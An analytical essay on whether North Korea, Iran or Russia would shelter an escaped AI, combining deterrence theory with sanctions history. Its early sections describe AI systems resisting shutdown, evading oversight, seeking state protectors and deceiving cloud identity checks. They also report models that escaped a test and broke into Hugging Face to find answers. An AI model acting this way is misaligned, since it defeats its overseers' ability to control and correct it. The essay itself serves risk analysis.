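# Whether heavily sanctioned states have anything left to lose by hosting a rogue AI

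## Rogue AI, hosting, and the sanctions on three countries

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer or any lawful operator and resists shutdown. Some writers on AI risk think that such a system, after escaping from the company that built it, would look for a government willing to protect it. North Korea, Iran and Russia are common candidates. The argument is that all three are already under heavy sanctions, so more condemnation would do them no further harm. Whether that is true depends on what each government still has that others could take away. No government is known to have hosted a rogue AI, so any estimate is a judgement based on the record of sanctions, trade and war and on earlier decisions by isolated governments.

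This definition of a rogue AI is narrower than newspaper usage, which covers almost any misbehaving system. It is close to one type of what specialists call loss of control. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the wording of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers cases where AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher then separates accidental cases, such as many interacting systems moving too fast for people to oversee, from adversarial ones, in which an AI intentionally works to undermine human control. A rogue AI belongs with the adversarial cases, because only a system that is trying to stay in operation has a reason to seek a protector.

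Stealing a model is, in principle, different from hosting a rogue AI. If a government has its spies copy a model and its engineers run the copy as an obedient tool, it has stolen software, but the AI has not gone rogue. In practice the two could be hard to tell apart, because the thieves might wrongly believe they controlled the AI. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, blogger Alvin Ånestrand's comparison of several fictional escape stories, includes one in which the AI gives itself to spies as part of its own plan.

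### What a rogue AI would need from a state

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, known as weights, that does nothing until it runs on suitable machines, so its first need is compute, meaning specialised chips and data centres. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI would depend on to survive: data centres, networks, power, factories and autonomous robots. It would need all five to function worldwide, but some of them would be enough for it to survive in a single locality or region. A single friendly state is therefore valuable, because a government with its own power stations, its own network and a few data centres might keep a system running after every other country had shut it out.

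Electricity use is harder to hide than software. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio estimated in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that a 10,000-chip cluster of the kind used to train large language models consumes around a million watts. The newest data centres draw far more. A private accomplice would have trouble explaining a load that size to the local utility, but a government often owns the utility.

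*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025) describes a scenario in which most rogue AIs spend their time earning money, legally or otherwise, and use much of it to rent more computing power. Governments require cloud companies to check who their customers are, so the AIs have to hack, bribe, deceive or borrow identities to get past the checks. A state could remove that obstacle by supplying a legal owner and a bank account. In another story that Ånestrand compares, an escaped AI telephones the US president with demands. Its author guesses that the AI wants more compute, wealth, influence and perhaps materials for drones and robots, which are things a government could offer.

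The remaining need is protection from shutdown, which a state can provide better than any criminal gang or dishonest cloud company. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutting down an AI that runs only in data centres as relatively straightforward. Once a system has spread across personal computers, shutting it down becomes much harder and may not be feasible. An AI small enough to run on personal computers therefore needs a protector less than a large and capable one, which depends on data centres. Any government that knows which building such a system occupies can send the police. If that government refuses, other states have poor options. Gruetzemacher sets most of the geopolitics aside but says that dealing with an entrenched system will require either coordination between countries or violating another nation's sovereignty.

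### Open and secret hosting

Hosting means that a government knowingly gives a rogue AI computers, power, network access or protection from shutdown. Any one of these is enough. If an AI rents servers in Moscow under a false name, the Russian government is not hosting it, because it doesn't know the AI is there. If officials find out and decide to leave the AI running, the government becomes a host, even if it supplied none of the hardware.

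A government could host a rogue AI openly. It might announce that the AI was under its jurisdiction, give it some legal status, and bargain with other states over its conduct. Or it could host in secret and deny everything. An open host faces whatever penalty other states are willing to impose. For a secret host, the expected penalty is that same penalty multiplied by the chance that other states find out and can prove it well enough to act, which is the problem of attribution. If a government puts that chance at one in five, even a severe penalty counts for only a fifth as much in its calculation.

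The AI would probably prefer secrecy too. When planning the later part of his story, Ånestrand expected his most capable escaped system to lie low to avoid provoking extreme countermeasures, such as a worldwide effort to shut down AI chips. However, secrecy limits what the host can gain. A hidden AI can write software, steal money or do research, but its host cannot use it to threaten anyone without revealing that it exists. Some governments might compromise by neither confirming nor denying an arrangement that foreign intelligence services suspect.

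A government might also come to host a rogue AI gradually. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that smaller wars could push governments to deploy AI systems that they control poorly, and to give those systems intelligence and decision-making work that they lack the people to do. They are mainly concerned with AI that a state itself uses. But a ministry that relies on such a system may be slow to switch it off when it stops obeying, and once officials know this and do nothing, the case fits the definition of hosting. Kempkey and colleagues call their argument the most speculative of their three hypotheses. It also depends on states outside the great powers obtaining very capable AI.

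### Where the idea comes from

Little has been written on the subject. In one early exchange on an online forum, a participant expected rogue AIs to seek human allies and expected some groups of people to accept. The example was an AI that escapes from OpenAI's servers and allies with North Korea. The two sides disagreed about whether this would be a technical failure or a political one. One argued that the trouble would never have arisen if the developer had solved the technical problem of keeping its AI under control. The other replied that an AI allied with North Korea is simply on the side of someone its makers dislike, and that wars come mostly from the breakdown of institutions that keep the peace. The first participant granted that a political solution was possible in principle, since an AI could find no faction to join if people had settled their conflicts, but thought this might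 be much harder than the engineering. The exchange used North Korea as a convenient example of an adversary and did not make the case that its government would accept such an alliance.

Ånestrand's more detailed scenario branches off from *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form by the AI Futures Project, and supposes that self-copying AIs spread across the internet from the middle of 2026. Many countries make it a crime to pay or assist them, but some nations "simply embrace the enhanced labor force". Ånestrand does not name these nations, and the motive he gives is economic. A poor country in good standing, or a rich one short of workers, might have the same motive as a sanctioned state. The scenario also includes secret private hosts. A cloud company, or one of its employees, realises that a customer is probably a highly capable AI and that telling the authorities would mean confiscation without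 compensation, and sells access to the model instead.

The scenario's forecast has not been accurate so far. It predicted about 100,000 rogue AIs in operation by November 2026, and there is no public sign of anything like that. The scenario is useful for the incentives it describes, which do not depend on the dates.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats a powerful rogue AI as a possible new class of threat actor, one that could endanger the United States as seriously as a hostile state can. It notes that traditional defence planning considers only human adversaries, state or non-state. A hosted AI would involve both an AI and a human adversary, because attacking it would also mean attacking its host country.

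### How near the possibility is

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had left their test environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI said the models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which store AI models and data, to look for the test's answers. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI noticed.

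Whether the July models were rogue is in dispute. The security expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American, "Was this really running amok? No." The Astral Codex Ten post *The Hugging Face Incident* considers the event more important, as a textbook case of an AI pursuing success in ways its makers never intended. But it also reports the policy analyst Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. The July models were not rogue by that standard or by the definition used for hosting. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) points out that their weights never left OpenAI's machines, so someone could have unplugged those machines as a last resort. OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model involved. A foreign protector would not yet be useful to an AI that its developer can still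 shut down.

The best outside assessment, from a few months earlier, is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that AI agents inside those companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not make them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. METR expected such deployments to become substantially more robust in the following months.

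Before a state could host it, a rogue AI would still have to copy its weights out, keep running somewhere in the meantime, reach officials with the authority to make a deal, and persuade them that it was neither a fraud nor an American trap. Nobody has observed an AI doing all of this. The early steps look much more likely than they did in 2025, while the later ones depend more on the government than on the AI.

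### The sanctions on North Korea, Iran and Russia

Sanctions are penalties short of war that states use to change another state's conduct or limit what it can do. The United Nations Security Council can adopt sanctions that bind every member state, but a resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from any of the five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. National sanctions, which usually include the European Union's joint measures, bind only the people and companies under the jurisdiction of the state or bloc that adopts them. American sanctions reach furthest because so many international payments are made in dollars and therefore pass through American banks.

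Secondary sanctions extend that reach to outsiders by penalizing firms or banks in third countries for dealing with a sanctioned state. A bank in Dubai or Shanghai that handles payments for an Iranian company may break no law of its own country, but Washington can still cut it off from the dollar system. For most sizable banks, that threat outweighs the business at stake. Any secondary sanctions that the United States and its partners have not yet imposed remain available as further penalties.

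Sanctions also differ in what they restrict. Trade measures ban the sale or purchase of particular goods, financial sanctions freeze assets and shut banks out of payment systems, travel bans stop named officials from crossing borders, and arms embargoes block weapons transfers. Trade measures directly affect hosting because American export controls bar the sale of advanced AI chips to all three countries. Each would have to get hardware for a large AI through smugglers or suppliers beyond American reach, so these countries can offer a rogue AI protection more easily than compute.

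North Korea has been under American embargo since the Korean War began in 1950. The Security Council imposed sanctions in October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test, and tightened them after later nuclear and missile tests, with especially severe rounds in 2016 and 2017. China and Russia voted for every round. The European Union, Japan and South Korea added their own sanctions.

The United States first sanctioned Iran in November 1979, after students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and later widened the sanctions over Iran's support for armed groups and its nuclear programme. The UN began imposing sanctions in December 2006, when Iran would not stop enriching uranium. A 2015 agreement lifted most of the nuclear-related sanctions in return for limits on the programme. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, including secondary ones.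 The UN sanctions returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany invoked snapback, the procedure for restoring them. Its drafters designed it so that a veto could not block it. The sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Russia and China rejected the restoration as invalid.

The United States, the European Union and several allies imposed sanctions on Russia in March 2014 over its annexation of Crimea. They greatly expanded these after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, freezing central bank reserves, excluding major banks from the SWIFT payment-messaging network and restricting exports of technology. Britain, Canada, Japan and others joined them, while China, India and most of the developing world did not. There are no UN sanctions on Russia over the war, because Russia can veto them in the Security Council.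 It could also veto any UN penalty for hosting a rogue AI, or any new UN measure against North Korea or Iran.

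## Why further condemnation might cost a sanctioned state little

In its strongest form, the argument that North Korea, Iran and Russia have little to lose by sheltering a rogue AI has four steps:

1. Other states can impose only so much punishment.
2. These three governments are already close to that limit.
3. A new offence would therefore bring them little extra punishment.
4. A threat of little extra punishment does not deter.

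Most sanctions have a limit because they work by cutting something off. SWIFT cannot expel the same bank twice, and a country that already buys nothing from North Korea cannot buy less. After decades of such measures, many of them have plausibly done nearly all they can. Saturation is the point at which adding more of one kind of penalty causes the target little further loss. A government can reach that point with UN resolutions and still have customers, ports and a leader to lose through other kinds of penalty.

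The idea that North Korea has nothing to lose is at least twenty years old. In *The Debate over North Korea* (2004), an exchange between two political scientists, Victor Cha suggested that Pyongyang staged limited acts of violence so that it could bargain its way out of the resulting crises. He thought this was risky but rational for "a country that has nothing to lose and nothing to negotiate with". David Kang replied that the threat of retaliation had kept North Korea from aggression for more than fifty years and that nothing had changed. But Cha agreed with Kang that Pyongyang was deterred from invading the South again, the act that would have had the worst consequences for North Korea. They disagreed about smaller provocations, and it is not obvious whether Pyongyang would see hosting a rogue AI as more like a naval skirmish or more like an invasion.

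### Marginal deterrence

The reasoning comes from criminal law. In *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), the Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria warned that if two crimes of different gravity carry the same punishment, "there is nothing to deter men from committing the greater" whenever it brings a greater advantage. He added that the human body can suffer only to a certain degree, and beyond that point punishment cannot increase with the gravity of the crime. He also thought people grow used to harsh punishments, so that within a hundred years breaking on the wheel frightens them no more than prison once did.

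Economists call the missing element marginal deterrence, which means discouraging a worse act by reserving a further penalty for it. George Stigler gave the standard example in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1974, first published 1970). If a thief would lose a hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000.

Stigler put the algebra in a footnote, using a formula from his fellow economist Gary Becker. Suppose a crime brings a gain of Y, the chance of capture is p and the fine is f. If U stands for how much the criminal values a given sum, the expected value of the crime is

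pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

If p and f don't depend on the size of the crime, this expression always rises with Y, so the criminal does best to commit the largest crime available. The only remedy is to make the fine, the chance of capture, or both rise with Y.

The argument about sanctioned states treats hosting as the larger crime and assumes that the penalty, f, has stopped rising, but the chance of conviction, p, can still rise. Stigler expected it to, because a state pursues the perpetrator of a serious crime more tenaciously than a petty thief. Foreign intelligence services would presumably put far more effort into finding a hosted AI than into finding a shipload of smuggled coal. The expected penalty can therefore keep rising after the penalty itself has reached its maximum, since doubling the chance of conviction raises it as much as doubling the fine. Beccaria went further and held that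 a small but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a terrible one that the offender hopes to escape.

A secret host is also more likely to be exposed the longer it operates. Stigler gives the chance of at least one detection over n offences as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Hosting is like a repeated offence because a data centre has to run every day, whereas a single theft is over quickly. If a government faces a 10% chance of exposure each year, the chance over five years is about 41%.

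Other parts of the theory favour the pessimists. According to Stigler, convicting innocent people encourages crime, because they suffer the penalty without having had the gain. If Washington punished Iran on thin evidence for hosting a rogue AI, Tehran would have less reason to refuse a real one that asked for help later. Beccaria observed that very severe punishments lead people to commit further crimes to avoid the penalty for the first. Sanctioned governments already do something similar when they smuggle goods to get round an embargo, and a rogue AI that could earn or steal foreign currency would give them another way round it. So sanctions may make hosting more valuable to a state, as well as leaving it with less to lose.

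One remedy would be to punish lesser offences more lightly, keeping harsher penalties in reserve. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, modelled this for people who choose how much harm to do and authorities who watch all of them equally closely. They found that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that the law should permit some very minor acts. But a legislature can write a whole scale of penalties at once, whereas sanctions on Iran or Russia have piled up over years, from many governments with different grievances, and nobody designed them to leave room for an offence involving AI. Jeremy Bentham complained in *The Rationale of Punishment* that the maxim that punishments should be proportionate to offences was "more oracular than instructive" until someone laid down rules for applying it. No such rules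 appear to exist for hosting a rogue AI, so a government considering it would have to guess at the penalty.

Sanctions also differ from a criminal punishment such as cutting off a hand, because the states that impose them can offer to lift them. Even a heavily punished government may therefore have future relief to lose, if it believes the offer.

### Shaming and defiance

Condemnation might even strengthen a leader at home. Rochelle Terman, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, has found that governments often provoke a backlash when they criticise one another over human rights. People resent instructions from foreigners, so leaders gain support by resisting them and lose it by giving in. Terman's main example, in an essay for Public Seminar, is a 2009 Ugandan bill against homosexuality, some versions of which included the death penalty. Western donors condemned it and suspended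 aid. Ugandans came to see the bill as a symbol of national independence, and parliament passed it unanimously, although President Yoweri Museveni had by all accounts wanted something milder.

A leader can also seek condemnation. In *State shaming often ineffective*, Terman suggested to CISAC that Vladimir Putin might promote a law because he knew the West would denounce it and Russians would resent the denunciation. Terman thought this probably happened with Russia's law against "gay propaganda".

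Rebecca Adler-Nissen's *Stigma Management in International Relations* (2014) draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman to distinguish three ways a state can respond to stigma. It can accept the judgement and reform, as West Germany gradually did after 1945. It can deny that the label fits, as Austria did in 2000 when fourteen EU members froze diplomatic contacts over a far-right party in its government. They ended the freeze after seven months, with the party still in office. The most complete form of defiance is to turn the stigma into "an emblem of pride", as Cuba did. The American embargo gave Fidel Castro a cause. In 2009 the UN General Assembly condemned the embargo by 187 votes to 3, and by then several of Washington's closest allies had made it illegal for their citizens to comply with it.

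If hosting a rogue AI worked like this, condemnation would count as a benefit. There are several reasons to doubt that it would.

The first is secrecy. Terman tentatively suggests that defiance starts with the public, whose indignation then gives leaders a reason to resist. When a government hides an AI in a military data centre, the public doesn't know there is anything to defend. The government could try to rally people after being exposed, but it could hardly have planned on that while hoping to stay hidden. Terman also suspects that democracies are more prone to this kind of defiance because their leaders depend more on voters, which makes the argument a poor guide to North Korea in particular.

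Jack Snyder's *Backlash against human rights shaming* (2019) finds that anger and resistance are most likely when cultural outsiders seem to condemn local social practices. Sheltering an American company's rogue AI is not a local social practice, but a government might still present it as a matter of sovereignty or technological pride, and some of its citizens would probably agree.

Who does the condemning matters more. Terman told UChicago News that criticism from a rival is easy to make and easy to dismiss, whereas criticism from a strategic partner is more credible and more damaging, because the target wants to keep the relationship. Partners are reluctant to criticise for the same reason, so most public shaming comes from rivals, whose criticism is least likely to work. The long record of failed condemnations is therefore a biased sample, with many American statements about Iran and very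 few Chinese ones.

Adler-Nissen argues that the effect of condemnation depends heavily on whether the target and its critics share the norm in question. A norm against sheltering rogue AIs barely exists yet. But an AI that escapes its host's control could damage any country with computers, including the host's partners, so objections might spread well beyond the West. The UN sanctions on North Korea are some precedent, because China and Russia backed them although they seldom join Western criticism on human rights. Cuba, by contrast, had outside support when it defied the United States. It received Soviet subsidies during the Cold War and Venezuelan oil later, and Latin American leaders admired its defiance. A host that had alarmed its own suppliers would have much less support.

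Condemnation of Russia over Crimea in 2014 did not prevent the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but the penalties may have failed because they were too light, which is almost the opposite of saturation. *When Stigmatization Fails*, an article on this case, puts much of the blame on other states, which struggled to keep a committed group of critics together and did not impose enough loss of status or money. It also gives some weight to Russia's counter-accusations.

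Condemnation can also lead to more harmful measures. In a passage from her book quoted by Inside Story, Terman objects to calling shaming "cheap talk", because countries depend on one another for trade, security cooperation and prestige, and can withhold all of these. A Chinese statement deploring North Korean conduct might do no damage in itself, but Pyongyang would read it for signs of whether China might cut fuel supplies the next winter.

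### Leaders who think they are losing

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people choose between risky options. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position, and a loss feels worse than an equal gain feels good. When every option is a loss, they tend to gamble. Most people, for example, choose an 80% chance of losing $4,000 over a certain loss of $3,000, even though the gamble's average loss is larger, at $3,200.

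For a leader who expects slow decline under sanctions, refusing the AI means accepting that decline, while hosting it offers some chance of escape and some chance of disaster. In *Is There Still a Rational North Korean Option for War?*, Cha (1998) argued similarly about a far graver choice, that the more North Korea's leaders saw their situation as a losing one, the greater the danger that they would attack first, even without hope of victory. Under prospect theory, each further loss also feels smaller than the one before, which gives a psychological reason why more condemnation might matter little to a state that is already heavily sanctioned.

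The basic findings are solid. *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (2020) repeated the original questions with 4,098 people in 19 countries, and 94% of the results held up, though some effects were weaker. Politicians seem to show the same pattern less strongly. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?* (2016), Dutch members of parliament departed from strict calculation in the way the theory predicts, but by less than other people. In *How politicians make decisions under risk*, politicians facing losses were less drawn to gambles than students were. Nobody has run such tests on Kim Jong Un or the Russian Security Council, and people who have survived decades in those systems may be unusually cautious or bold.

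Even if the theory applies to such leaders, it does not clearly predict that they would host a rogue AI. People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight, which is one explanation for why they buy insurance. The worst outcomes for a host, such as an air attack on the capital or a coup, are unlikely, so a leader who exaggerated their chances would be more careful than one who weighed them accurately.

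The reference point also matters, because a government that has lived under sanctions for a generation may have stopped comparing itself with the country it would have been without them. It may now treat its present trade, its security and its leader's hold on power as normal. In that case it would not see itself as losing, and because people fear losses more than they value gains, it would guard what it has. So it is hard to claim both that these governments have got used to sanctions and that sanctions have made them desperate.

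### Adapting to sanctions

Good evidence supports the claim that heavily sanctioned states have got used to sanctions, at least for trade. *Busted Sanctions*, Bryan Early's book on how third countries undermine embargoes, reports that as Washington tightened its restrictions on Iran in the 1990s, middlemen in the United Arab Emirates made larger profits and the Iranian regime felt little additional pressure. American and Iranian firms both moved to Dubai to keep doing business. When Early visited in 2005, scores of wooden cargo boats were waiting at the docks with American goods for Iran.

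Peter Andreas, who studies smuggling, argues that sanctions draw political leaders, organised crime and cross-border smugglers into a partnership that can outlast the sanctions. The government has already set up front companies, found willing banks and bribed customs officers, so much of the cost of evasion is sunk. It responds to another sanction of the same type by using this network a little more. The same network could also bring in chips for a hosted AI, so hosting would be cheaper for a state practised in smuggling than for one new to it.

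But each adaptation only helps with particular problems. A network built to sell oil under a false flag is no help if the buyer no longer wants the oil. Smuggling also leaves a country dependent on a few discreet trading partners instead of many open ones, and those few are very hard to replace. Iran's trade through Dubai, for example, depended on the Emirati authorities allowing it. Early's example also predates the United States' large-scale use of secondary sanctions against foreign banks. An experienced smuggler loses little if a new offence only adds to the list of banned transactions, but that experience may be worth much less if the offence frightens the middlemen.

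### A rule for the decision

How much the argument proves depends on how large a part condemnation plays in the whole decision. One way to set out the decision is as an inequality. A government hosts if

V > H + p(S + T + R + mM + lL)

V is the benefit the government expects from the AI, such as money, research or hacking. H is the harm the AI may do to its host, for example by taking over government networks. H is outside the bracket because the host may suffer it even if nobody finds out about the hosting. The losses inside the bracket occur only if the hosting is exposed. The chance that the hosting is discovered and attributed to the government is p, which is close to 1 if the government hosts openly.

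The values below are invented and do not describe any real country. The units are arbitrary.

| Term | Meaning | Value | Amount in bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | Added sanctions and condemnation | 1 | 1 |
| T | Lost trade and oil income | 20 | 20 |
| R | Lost sanctions relief | 10 | 10 |
| mM | Chance of military strikes × loss from them | 0.1 × 200 | 20 |
| lL | Chance that the leader loses life or power × that loss | 0.02 × 500 | 10 |
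| Total | | | 61 |

If p is 0.5, the expected loss is half of 61, or 30.5, and the government should host only if V exceeds H by more than that. If the argument about condemnation is entirely right and S is zero, the bracket falls to 60 and the expected loss to 30. If defiance were so popular at home that condemnation became a benefit worth 5 units, the expected loss would still be 27.5.

Better detection matters more than S. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.61 to the expected cost, which is more than S adds in total.

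Each term should count only the change that hosting causes. If a country already faces a 10% chance of air strikes and hosting would raise it to 20%, then m is 0.1, because the government would face the other 10% anyway. Any new sanction that stops oil sales belongs in T. S covers only the remaining penalties, such as resolutions, diplomatic isolation and sanctions on people and firms that are already cut off.

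A strike on a country may also kill its leader, so it is easy to count the leader's death in both M and L. The simplest solution is to let L cover the leader's death or removal from any cause, including an air strike, and let M cover everything else that strikes would destroy. Suppose that one strike campaign in ten would kill the leader, and that M had included this. It would account for 50 of M's 200 units (a tenth of 500), and so for 5 units in the bracket. If those same deaths also made up half of the 2% in l, the bracket would contain another 5 units for the same event. Correcting this would bring the total to 56 and the expected cost to 28, a change five times as large as the one from removing S.

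The rule simplifies by treating a government as one person adding up losses, when generals, bankers and the leader's family may each have something different at stake. A dictator may also care far more about L than about a fall in national income. But the result for condemnation does not depend on the exact figures, as long as the other terms are much larger than S. Even then, the argument shows only that S is small.

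### The stronger version

Someone who believes these states have nothing to lose can reply that the other terms are small too. Trade partners may have decided to keep buying whatever happens, which would make T close to zero. A government that has stopped expecting sanctions relief has no R to lose. If its leaders think the United States will attack them regardless, or never will, hosting barely changes m, and a leader whom foreign governments already want dead may see little change in l. In the extreme case, where only S remains, the expected cost in the example falls from 30.5 to 0.5. Almost any useful AI would then be worth hosting, unless the government feared the AI itself, a risk (H) that sanctions do not reduce.

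This version is much harder to dismiss, but it requires several unrelated things to be saturated at once. With T and R at zero and the military and personal risks unchanged, the expected cost is still 15.5. There is also reason to think that each further loss of trade hurts more. Economists generally assume that money matters more to people the less of it they have, and Stigler infers from this that a theft of $1,000 does more than twice the harm of a theft of $500. By the same logic, a country that has already lost most of its foreign customers would suffer more from losing the last one than it did from losing the first. Prospect theory predicts the opposite, that each further loss feels smaller. Which is closer to the truth for Pyongyang, Tehran or Moscow depends on what each still receives from abroad, who could stop it, and whether they would.

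## Penalties not yet used and relief that could be lost

None of the three countries is maximally sanctioned, if that means every available penalty is in force and other states enforce it. Other governments have considered further penalties against each country and held back. Each can also hope for some relief from existing penalties. In the rule for deciding whether to host, most of the unused penalties would count as lost trade (T), because they work by scaring away customers and banks. The loss of possible relief is a separate term, R.

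### Why the number of designations is a poor measure

News reports often measure sanctions by counting designations, meaning the people, companies and ships that a government has blacklisted. In March 2022 the compliance database Castellum.AI counted more than 5,500 against Russia, about 3,600 against Iran and about 2,100 against North Korea. By this measure Russia was the most sanctioned country in the world, but it was still selling oil and gas to much of Europe. North Korea had fewer than half as many, but UN resolutions barred it from exporting coal, iron ore, textiles or fish.

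Some designations do far more harm to the target than others. A sanctioned state can easily replace a front company in Hong Kong but may be unable to replace a bank. In 2005 an American action against one small Macau bank, Banco Delta Asia, led the local authorities to freeze about $25 million in North Korean accounts and frightened banks elsewhere into dropping North Korean customers.

A rising number of sanctions designations can be a sign that evasion is working, since the US Treasury has to add new names whenever smugglers set up new companies. In *U.S. continues to ratchet up sanctions against trade with Iran* (2026), the law firm Davis Polk lists six rounds of designations against Iran's trade between 2 June and 24 July 2026. Nearly 60 more names followed on 24 August, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a campaign called Operation Economic Outcast. Davis Polk judged the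 new measures "more incremental than the rhetoric around them may suggest".

The Treasury designated dozens more people and entities in November. *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (Shalal, 2026) reports that the Treasury also identified nearly $15 billion of transactions between January 2025 and August 2026 with possible links to Iranian shadow banking. That is about $750 million a month, over a period in which the list of names kept growing. The sum might have been larger without the designations, but the number of names does not show whether it would have been.

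### North Korea

North Korea faces the broadest UN sanctions of any country. Security Council resolutions ban most of its main exports and forbid it to trade in arms or send workers abroad. A December 2017 resolution limits its imports to 500,000 barrels of refined fuel and 4 million barrels of crude oil a year. These rules have no expiry date, and only another Council vote can lift them.

Enforcement of UN sanctions on North Korea has weakened. A UN panel of eight experts, including one from China and one from Russia, used to investigate violations and publish its findings. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate while China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April. That October the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. It can collect much of the same evidence, but it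 has no UN mandate and consists of the United States and its allies. Beijing and Moscow can therefore dismiss its reports more easily, whereas China would have found it awkward to reject a finding that a Chinese expert had signed. That would matter in a dispute over whether AI chips had reached a data centre near Pyongyang.

The Open Source Centre, a British research group, used satellite images of tankers to estimate that Russia supplied North Korea with more than a million barrels of oil between March and November 2024, over twice the annual limit for refined fuel under sanctions.

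Some governments still act on the UN rules. Cambodia has seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, according to a US government document described in *Cambodia seized three ships for carrying North Korean cargo, US says* (Jooheon Kim, 2026). The European Union has also created an office to design and enforce its sanctions on Russia and North Korea and to counter evasion (Sokolin, 2026, *EU establishes new sanctions office targeting Russia, North Korea*).

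The obvious unused penalty is a lower fuel limit. The 2017 resolution committed the Council to restrict fuel further if North Korea tested another intercontinental missile. After North Korea did so, the United States proposed in May 2022 to cut the limits to 3 million barrels of crude and 375,000 of refined fuel, but China and Russia vetoed the proposal. New UN penalties are unlikely while China and Russia oppose them. Without a Council vote, China could still cut off the crude oil it supplies, and Washington could sanction the larger Chinese banks and traders that handle North Korean business. Strict enforcement of the existing limits would probably hurt Pyongyang more than any new resolution.

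### Iran

The United States has already banned nearly all direct dealings with Iran and has very little ordinary trade left to ban. In August the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, looked for permissions it could still withdraw. According to Davis Polk, it suspended five standing licences that covered family remittances, university exchanges, conferences and sport.

The UN sanctions that snapback restored cover arms, missiles and nuclear work, but they have never banned Iranian oil sales. Russia and China, two of the countries most able to arm Iran, reject the sanctions and so feel free to ignore the arms embargo.

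Most of the remaining penalties are secondary sanctions. The August measures exposed foreigners to them for dealing with five more sectors of Iran's economy: aviation, digital assets, gold, shipping and technology. Davis Polk thought this added little to the Treasury's already very wide legal powers. At the time of its analysis, no measures against foreign banks had followed. Within a week of Bessent's announcement, Boston 25 News reported sanctions on a Turkish bank, Golden Global Yatirim Bankasi. The Treasury accused the bank of helping Iran move oil revenue from China to Turkey and turn it into cash and gold.

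Washington has treated China's large banks more gently. Bloomberg's *Bessent Says Chinese Banks Warned About Iran Sanctions Risk* (2026) reports that the Treasury sent letters to two unnamed Chinese banks in the spring. In April, the United States also sanctioned a Chinese refinery accused of buying Iranian oil. But on 23 September it was still declining to sanction Chinese banks, according to Mueller's *Trump skirts last Iran lever ahead of Xi visit* (2026).

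At most part of a large Chinese bank's business should count as something Iran could lose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted in April that China objects to American sanctions but its major banks and companies comply with them anyway, so the threat of sanctions has already had some of its effect. Iran's money moves mainly through smaller banks and front companies, and sanctions on a giant bank might hurt China more than Iran.

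Iran also had regional trade left to lose. The United Arab Emirates, whose merchants had helped Iran get round sanctions for decades, suspended all trade and financial dealings with it in August 2026 after a reported missile attack. Bessent said the decision was "not a coincidence", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's 'economic D-Day' threats become warnings for countries to sever financial ties* (2026). Whether American pressure or Emirati anger mattered more, Iran lost one of its three largest trading partners, which many years of American sanctions alone had not driven away.

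By November the Treasury was claiming, in *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran’s Oil Sector*, that Iran had loaded no oil onto ships since the August campaign began. If so, the American naval blockade has for now taken away most of the seaborne oil income that further sanctions might have threatened. Iran now mainly stands to lose the chance of getting that income back.

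### Russia

Sanctions on Russia are the furthest from complete of the three, because no UN sanctions bind its trading partners. Europe alone could still impose several large penalties. The European Union has frozen about €210 billion of Russia's central bank reserves but has not confiscated them, and in December 2025 its leaders chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of using the reserves to back a loan. The EU was still buying Russian gas in 2026, though a law adopted that January ends imports of liquefied gas under long-term contracts at the start of 2027 and pipeline gas later that year. Neither the EU nor the United States imposed full blocking sanctions on Rosatom, the state nuclear company, in the first four years of the war, because power stations in both used its fuel.

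The main American option is to penalise Russia's foreign customers, as Washington has threatened to do with Iran's. Since December 2023 the Treasury has had the authority to cut off foreign banks that finance Russia's arms industry. It could also penalise more of the refiners and banks that deal with Rosneft and Lukoil, the Russian oil companies it sanctioned in October 2025. In the spring of 2026, however, it temporarily waived some of its sanctions on Russian oil.

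### Why penalties stay unused

Governments hold back most of these penalties because using them would hurt their own people too. In 2026, for example, after war around the Persian Gulf pushed up oil prices, the Treasury tried to bring them down by issuing a waiver that let Russian oil reach buyers. It also issued a one-time waiver for Iranian oil already at sea, although the United States was at war with Iran. Semafor's *Treasury directs banks to steer clear of China's 'teapot' refineries* reports that officials later let the Iranian waiver lapse but renewed the Russian one, and that Bessent said this renewal would be the last.

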